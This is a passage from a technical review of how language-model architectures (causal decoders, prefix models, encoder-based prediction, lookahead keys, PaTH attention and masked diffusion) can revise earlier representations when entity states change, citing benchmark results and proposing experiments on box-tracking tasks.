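The same shortcut exists in a repeated story. When a model reaches "The key is in Box" for the second time, the easiest way to predict the next token is to copy "1" from the first occurrence, which doesn't require representing that the key has moved. The mask allows an updated vector at this point, but the prediction task does little to encourage one.

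### Weighing the explanations

Repeating a prompt may help because the model reads the context again after seeing the question. It may also help because early words can draw on later parts of the context. Repeated prompts usually allow both, but other arrangements allow one without the other.

| Order | Context can use the question | Early context can use later context | Result compared with context, question |
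|---|---|---|---|
| Question, context | yes | no | worse |
| Question, context, question | yes | no | no clear difference |
| Context, context, question | no | yes | not tested in these studies |
| Context, question, context, question | yes | yes | often better |

The first row comes from Ok and Lee, who also tried questions without answer options. When five passages accompanied each question, putting the question only at the start lowered the score by 15.14 points. The null result in the second row comes from Shaier and colleagues. Together, these results suggest that seeing the question early isn't enough to improve reading comprehension. Seeing it early may still account for much of the gain on NameIndex, where the question determines what to count, and for recurrent models, which have to select what to keep.

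Shaier and colleagues and Leviathan and colleagues both tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but on different benchmarks, so the second and fourth rows can't be compared on the same task. The third row would be the most useful addition, because it lets early context use later context without showing the question any earlier.

Another proposed explanation is that two copies make the content easier to find. The duplicate calculation counts against this, and so do Gong and colleagues' experiments with worked examples. Accuracy was higher when the text to be classified could attend to only one copy of each example than when it could attend to both. In a related test, Gong and colleagues varied how many examples each example could attend to. Accuracy was 60.8 percent when each example could attend only to itself and 74.3 percent when it could also attend to the other three. The text to be classified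 could attend to four examples in both cases, so the difference came from what the examples' vectors contained.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that a second reading lets the model do more computation on the question, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Adding full stops didn't help, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because models have little practice in using full stops for calculation, whereas a second copy gives them familiar words to process. The order effects are better evidence against it. Repeating the prompt helps more when the options come before the question, even though the repeated prompt is the same length in either order. Part of that difference may arise because the options-first order leaves more room for improvement.

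The best-supported explanation is that repetition gives words access to text that the mask had hidden from them. The experiments with answer options provide causal evidence for this, and echo embeddings show that the information reaches the second copy. The share of the benefit that comes from the question rather than the rest of the context probably depends on the task.

### Has anyone tested a changed state?

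None of these experiments isolates an updated entity state. The closest is a coin task in Xu and colleagues, where a coin starts heads up, several people flip it or leave it alone, and the model is asked whether it is still heads up.

| Model | Reasoning requested | One reading | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | no | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | yes | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| ChatGPT | no | 52.0% | 57.2% |
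| ChatGPT | yes | 88.8% | 95.2% |

Without reasoning, a second reading of the prompt barely helped on the coin task, given that guessing would be right about half the time. It improved accuracy more reliably when the model also wrote out the steps, perhaps because the model then read each step more accurately. The scores combine coins that ended up tails with those that returned to heads, and they can't be used to tell where the model held the coin's state.

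A better behavioural test would use the box task. Researchers could compare four prompts: one copy of the prompt, two copies, the context with the question on both sides, and the context twice before a single question. They would mark the second copy with words such as "The same text again:" so that the model doesn't treat it as a new set of events, and report results for changed and unchanged boxes separately. If repetition helps by updating early mentions, repeating the context before the question should help more with changed boxes than with unchanged ones, at least where both have room to improve.

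The remove tag marks an object as gone from every box, possibly because the object's name comes before the box number and so can't attend to it. If so, repeating the prompt should reduce the errors that Tang and colleagues found when two boxes held objects with the same name, since the name in the second copy can attend to the box number in the first.

To find out whether the second copy of an early mention holds the new state, a researcher could repeat only the description:

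> The key is in Box 1. The coin is in Box 2. Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3. The description at the start was: The key is in Box 1. The coin is in Box 2. Box 3 now contains the

A matching text would move the contents of Box 2 instead, so that the answer is "coin". The first description has identical vectors in both texts. The repeated description has the same words at the same positions, so its vectors can differ only because of information from the move sentence. The researcher would swap the repeated description's vectors between the two texts in every layer and leave those of the move sentence unchanged. If the answer changes from "key" to "coin", the model was using information about the move from the repeated description. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably using the move sentence itself.

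Even if the answer changes, the repeated words may have carried a copy of the instruction rather than the new contents of Box 3. A probe on the same vectors could help distinguish these two cases if the texts covered all four combinations of description and move, as in the earlier probe test for decoders.

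## Models that let earlier representations change

Repeating a prompt gives a decoder new vectors for the repeated words but leaves the original vectors unchanged. Some other models can revise their original vectors, so comparing decoders with them is one way to test how much decoders lose because they can't revise theirs.

### Sentences whose early words change meaning

In the sentence "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the grant seems at first to be what the professor noticed, but "gained" shows that "the grant" begins a new clause. Unlike when a key moves, nothing in the world has changed, because the first reading was never correct. A decoder still has the same difficulty, since it computed its vector for "noticed" before "gained" appeared.

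Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, studied such sentences in bidirectional encoders. They ran BERT from scratch on the first word, then on the first two, and so on. An eight-word sentence gives eight versions of the first word's vector, seven of the second's, and so on, for a total of 36 vectors per layer. In a decoder, all versions of a word's vector would be identical.

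BERT's vectors changed even in unambiguous sentences, so a shift alone doesn't show that the model had reinterpreted a word. On average, the next word shifted a word's top-layer vector by a cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39, where 0 means no change in direction. The word after that shifted it by only 0.09 to 0.12.

To isolate reinterpretation, Madureira and colleagues compared each ambiguous sentence with an unambiguous version, such as "The professor noticed that the grant gained more attention". While BERT processed "the grant", its vector for "noticed" was further from its final value in the ambiguous sentence than in the unambiguous one. One word after "gained", this difference had almost disappeared. At that point, the verb's vector shifted by an average of 0.15, compared with about 0.05 for an ordinary word at the same distance.

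The revisions also affected the choices of parsers built on such encoders. When the probabilities of a word's grammatical links shifted a lot, the parser usually chose a different link. The correlation between the two changes was 0.79 to 0.99 on ambiguous sentences.

These ambiguities last only three or four tokens, whereas a key may change location hundreds of words after it is first mentioned. The encoders were also trained on complete sentences, so the cut-off beginnings differed from their training data.

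### What a decoder does with the wrong reading

A decoder can partly avoid revision by keeping two readings of a sentence open. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found evidence of this in the small decoder Pythia-70m. They split its vectors into features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as the subject of a clause. When the model read "After the politician signed the bill", some active features supported reading "the bill" as the object of "signed", and others supported reading it as the subject of the next clause, as in "the bill was". Strengthening the subject features and switching off the object features reversed the model's preference for the next word.

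Hanna and Mueller then tested two accounts of what happens once the sentence is complete. In repair, later positions select the right grammatical features from those of the first reading. In reanalysis, later positions start again from neutral information, such as the words themselves, and may build new grammatical features.

They asked Gemma-2-2b yes-or-no questions about complete sentences. For example, they asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" about the sentence "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The answer is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 83.3 percent of questions correctly for sentences of the "professor" type and 70.9 percent for the "politician" type, where guessing would give 50 percent.

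The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those from the first reading, with shared features making up 0 percent of the combined set for the first type and 0.2 percent for the second. Manipulating the first-reading features also barely changed Gemma's accuracy, which is evidence against repair. But the most influential features at the question weren't grammatical. Many promoted "yes" or "no", including some that respond to phrases such as "Of course". This doesn't fit psychologists' account of reanalysis, in which people build a new grammatical structure.

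The low overlap is weak evidence by itself. Hanna and Mueller chose one set of features for its effect on words such as "was" and the other for its effect on "yes" and "no", so some difference was likely. Both sets leave out many features with small effects. The manipulation is better evidence against repair, but neither test can rule out reanalysis that the selected features don't capture. A model that computed 42 percent of the answers correctly and guessed the rest would score about 71 percent, so many of the answers on the harder type may involve no revision.

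### Two-way attention over the prompt

Four designs relax the causal mask during ordinary use of a language model. They differ in what later text can change and in what the software can store.

| Design | What later text can change | What can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | nothing | all keys and values |
| Prefix language model | prompt vectors, until the answer begins | keys and values, once the prompt is complete |
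| Encoder-only next-token prediction | every vector | nothing |
| Lookahead keys | one of each token's two keys | four sets of vectors, one of them updated at every step |
| Masked diffusion | every vector, at every step | nothing exactly |

A prefix language model removes the causal mask within the prompt and keeps it for the answer. For a prompt of m tokens, the mask entry in row i and column j is 0 if j ≤ i or j ≤ m, and minus infinity otherwise. The representation of the first mention of the key can therefore reflect the move, as in an encoder.

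When the user adds a sentence to the prompt, all the earlier vectors can change. In a conversation, the model must therefore recompute the earlier turns or leave their vectors without information from the new turn. Training is also less efficient, because only the tokens after the prompt provide a useful training signal.

Results for prefix models conflict. *Bitune* (2024) cites pretraining experiments in which they beat decoders. In the same year, Arora and colleagues judged that prefix models had shown no compelling benefit and noted that few developers had adopted them.

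*Bitune* keeps the normal causal pass over an instruction and mixes in the results of a second pass. With Gemma-2B, the average score was 46.9 when the second pass was also causal and 49.7 when it used two-way attention. Both versions process the instruction twice, so the extra pass can't explain the difference.

Other conversions of decoders had mixed results. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Gemma models did better on a set of language-understanding tests when fine-tuned with two-way attention than with the causal mask. Gong and colleagues' Llama models, which had no such training, had fallen to chance without the mask. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that switching a decoder to prefix attention made it worse at generating text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tested models that generate plans for making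 chemical compounds. A causal model scored 22.5 percent on its first suggestion, and a prefix model scored 13.8 percent. None of these scores separates changed entities from unchanged ones.

### Re-encoding the text for every token

*ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) lets the vectors at all earlier positions change each time a token is added. To predict token 26 of a text, its encoder processes the first 25 tokens with two-way attention and uses only the vector at position 25 for the prediction. To predict token 27, it processes the first 26 tokens from scratch. At each step, the encoder uses only the tokens written so far.

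Recomputing every token's representation each time a new token arrives, as an encoder must, takes much more computation than a decoder needs. To read 25 tokens one at a time, a decoder computes 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 attention scores per head and layer, while the encoder computes 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 625 = 5,525. For 1,000 tokens, the figures are about 500,000 and 334 million. Training is also slower, because each prediction needs its own pass.

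With only one layer, the encoder and the causally masked decoder are equivalent, because the last position attends to the same embeddings in both. From the second layer on, the encoder's last position can use vectors from earlier positions that already contain information about the newest token. Ewer and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting each design can compute some functions that the other can't.

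The Count3 task was designed to show where an encoder has an advantage over a decoder. Given n numbers, the model must count the pairs whose sum, added to the last number, is divisible by n, and output that count modulo n. A number may be paired with itself. For 1, 3, 2, 2, the answer is 2, because 1 + 1 + 2 and 3 + 3 + 2 are both divisible by 4. Each new number changes both n and the last number, so a decoder's earlier intermediate results become outdated, while an encoder can recompute them.

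If a plausible conjecture about the difficulty of the Count3 task holds, a decoder of fixed width needs more layers in proportion to the length of the list, while an encoder needs only a fixed number. Ewer and colleagues trained small models on sequences that began with 16 random numbers and continued to 64 by the Count3 rule. The encoder became almost perfect, but the decoder failed. A prefix model with two-way attention over the first 16 numbers did only slightly better than the decoder. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o also did poorly, even when the prompt included code for the calculation.

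In a related task, the fixed number 128 replaced n, the first number replaced the last, and the model only had to determine whether a suitable pair existed. With these changes, intermediate results stayed valid as the list grew. The decoder got 99.92 percent of whole sequences right and the encoder 99.50 percent. The task differs from Count3 in several ways, but the result fits the idea that decoders struggle when they have to redo earlier results.

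The gains on ordinary text were smaller. Perplexity was 104.6 for the encoder and 110.5 for a decoder of the same size. Error rates were 0.5 and 0.9 percent on questions about family relationships in short stories. Those relationships don't change during the story, so these questions didn't test updating either.

### Keys that change as the text continues

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, change only how later positions find an old token. Each token has an ordinary key, which stays fixed, and a lookahead key, which starts at zero. When token t arrives, the lookahead key u of each earlier token s becomes

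u(s, t) = u(s, t − 1) + σ(a(s, t))·v(t)

Here v(t) is a vector computed from the new token, a(s, t) measures how well tokens s and t match, and σ converts this score into a number between 0 and 1. So each token can add information to the keys of all the tokens before it.

Suppose the current position's query gives a score of c with the ordinary key and l with the lookahead key. The final score is

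c − l·σ(l)

The subtracted term is never below about −0.28, so a lookahead key can raise a score by at most about 0.28 but can lower it by any amount. With l = 3, the score falls by 2.86, which reduces the token's weight relative to an unaffected token to about 6 percent of what it would otherwise be. In the running example, "Move the key to Box 2" could in this way lower the attention weight on the record of Box 1.

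The value stays fixed, so a position that still attends to the old record retrieves the same content as before. The representation at the first "key" doesn't change either. Song and colleagues suggest that updating the values might also help, but leave an efficient method to future work.

The design avoids most of the computation that starting again would require. For each token, the cache holds four vectors per head instead of two, and the computation per new token still grows in proportion to the length of the text. An equivalent formula allows parallel training without computing every version of every key. A cache stored for a shared opening can still be reused, but each continuation needs its own copy because it changes the keys differently.

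Song and colleagues trained models with 0.16 to 1.3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Lookahead keys lowered the largest model's perplexity from 11.31 to 10.92. With five worked examples in the prompt, they also raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 50.0 to 51.8 percent, but without examples the gain was only 0.4 points. A version that limited how many following tokens each key could take in did equally well, so these results are little evidence that distant updates help. The paper motivates the method with ambiguous sentences, but its benchmarks don't test these or changes of state.

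A related method does have results on state tracking. In *PaTH Attention* (2025), every token between an old key and the current query contributes a matrix, and the product of these matrices determines the score. One such matrix is

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Box 2** | 1 | 0 |

If the two coordinates stood for boxes, this matrix would redirect a search for Box 1 to whatever the text had stored under Box 2, as a swap requires. Models with PaTH solved synthetic state-tracking tasks on which transformers with ordinary rotary position encoding struggled. The old values stay fixed in PaTH too, so the improvement comes from how the model looks them up.

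### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made up of blanks and fills them in over several steps. In LLaDA, a well-known early example, every position can attend to every other, so the vectors in the prompt can change as the answer is filled in. A cache from one step is therefore out of date at the next, and the model has to process the whole text again or use an approximation. Filling in several blanks at once can reduce the number of passes.

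During training, the model learns only from the blanked-out tokens. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*, Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) blanked out an average of 50 percent of tokens under one schedule and 36 percent under another. For a text of 25 tokens, that is about 12 or 9 predictions per pass, whereas a decoder makes 24.

A diffusion model can still keep the prompt's representations fixed. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps the causal mask on the prompt and uses two-way attention only in the answer, to reuse the weights of a trained decoder. Later tokens therefore can't change the representation of an early mention in the prompt, just as in any causal decoder. Two-way attention also doesn't determine the order in which a model writes its answer. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) observed that LLaDA mostly fills in its answers from left to right, with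 reversals of only one or two tokens.

In theory, these models are well suited to tracking changes. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that masked diffusion models can solve every problem that transformers can solve with written reasoning. They need far fewer steps on some problems, including those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. One such problem is tracking five objects through a series of swaps, since the objects have only 120 possible arrangements. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish that models learn them.

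Published benchmark results provide little evidence about this ability. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that two diffusion models beat the decoder Qwen2.5-7B on planning tasks. But *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the diffusion model LLaDA scored 49.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, below the 57.6 percent scored by LLaMA3-8B, a decoder of similar size. One of that benchmark's 23 tasks involves people swapping objects, but the total score doesn't show how either model did on it.

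### Tests on changed entities

One set of results appears to compare these designs on the box task. BabyLM, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, uses a version in which the model must give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Kosmopoulou and colleagues entered a diffusion model, and *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports scores for models trained to fill in blanks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports scores for GPT-BERT, a hybrid that can run with or without the causal mask.

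| Model | Attention | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words | causal | 34.6% |
| GPT-BERT, 100 million words | causal | 30.9% |
| GPT-BERT, baseline for the diffusion model | two-way | 39.9% |
| Masked diffusion model | two-way | 40.8% |
| Models from *Mask and You Shall Receive* | two-way | 43.6–44.2% |
| Untrained fill-in-the-blank models | two-way | about 42% |

The last row gives reason to doubt that the roughly ten-point advantage of two-way attention reflects better entity tracking. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found that models with random weights score about 42 percent. The scoring method blanks out each token of an answer in turn and adds up the log-probabilities. An untrained model gives every token a similar probability, so an answer's length can determine its total. In the trained models the paper examined, accuracy was lowest when nothing had happened to the box and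 highest after five operations, the reverse of what real tracking should produce. The causal scores are doubtful too, since GPT-BERT did worse with ten times as much training text.

PaTH, selective attention, and the chain attention of Fagnou and colleagues have improved results on some tasks with changing states, but all three leave the original vectors fixed. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a sound comparison on changed entities for designs that let those vectors change. The most direct evidence still comes from probing BART and T5 on the beaker texts.

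Madureira and colleagues recommend training one architecture twice on the same data, once with the causal mask and once without. Comparing the two models on the box task would show whether revising early mentions improves answers about changed boxes more than answers about unchanged ones. Scoring both models before training would show whether the test favours one of them.
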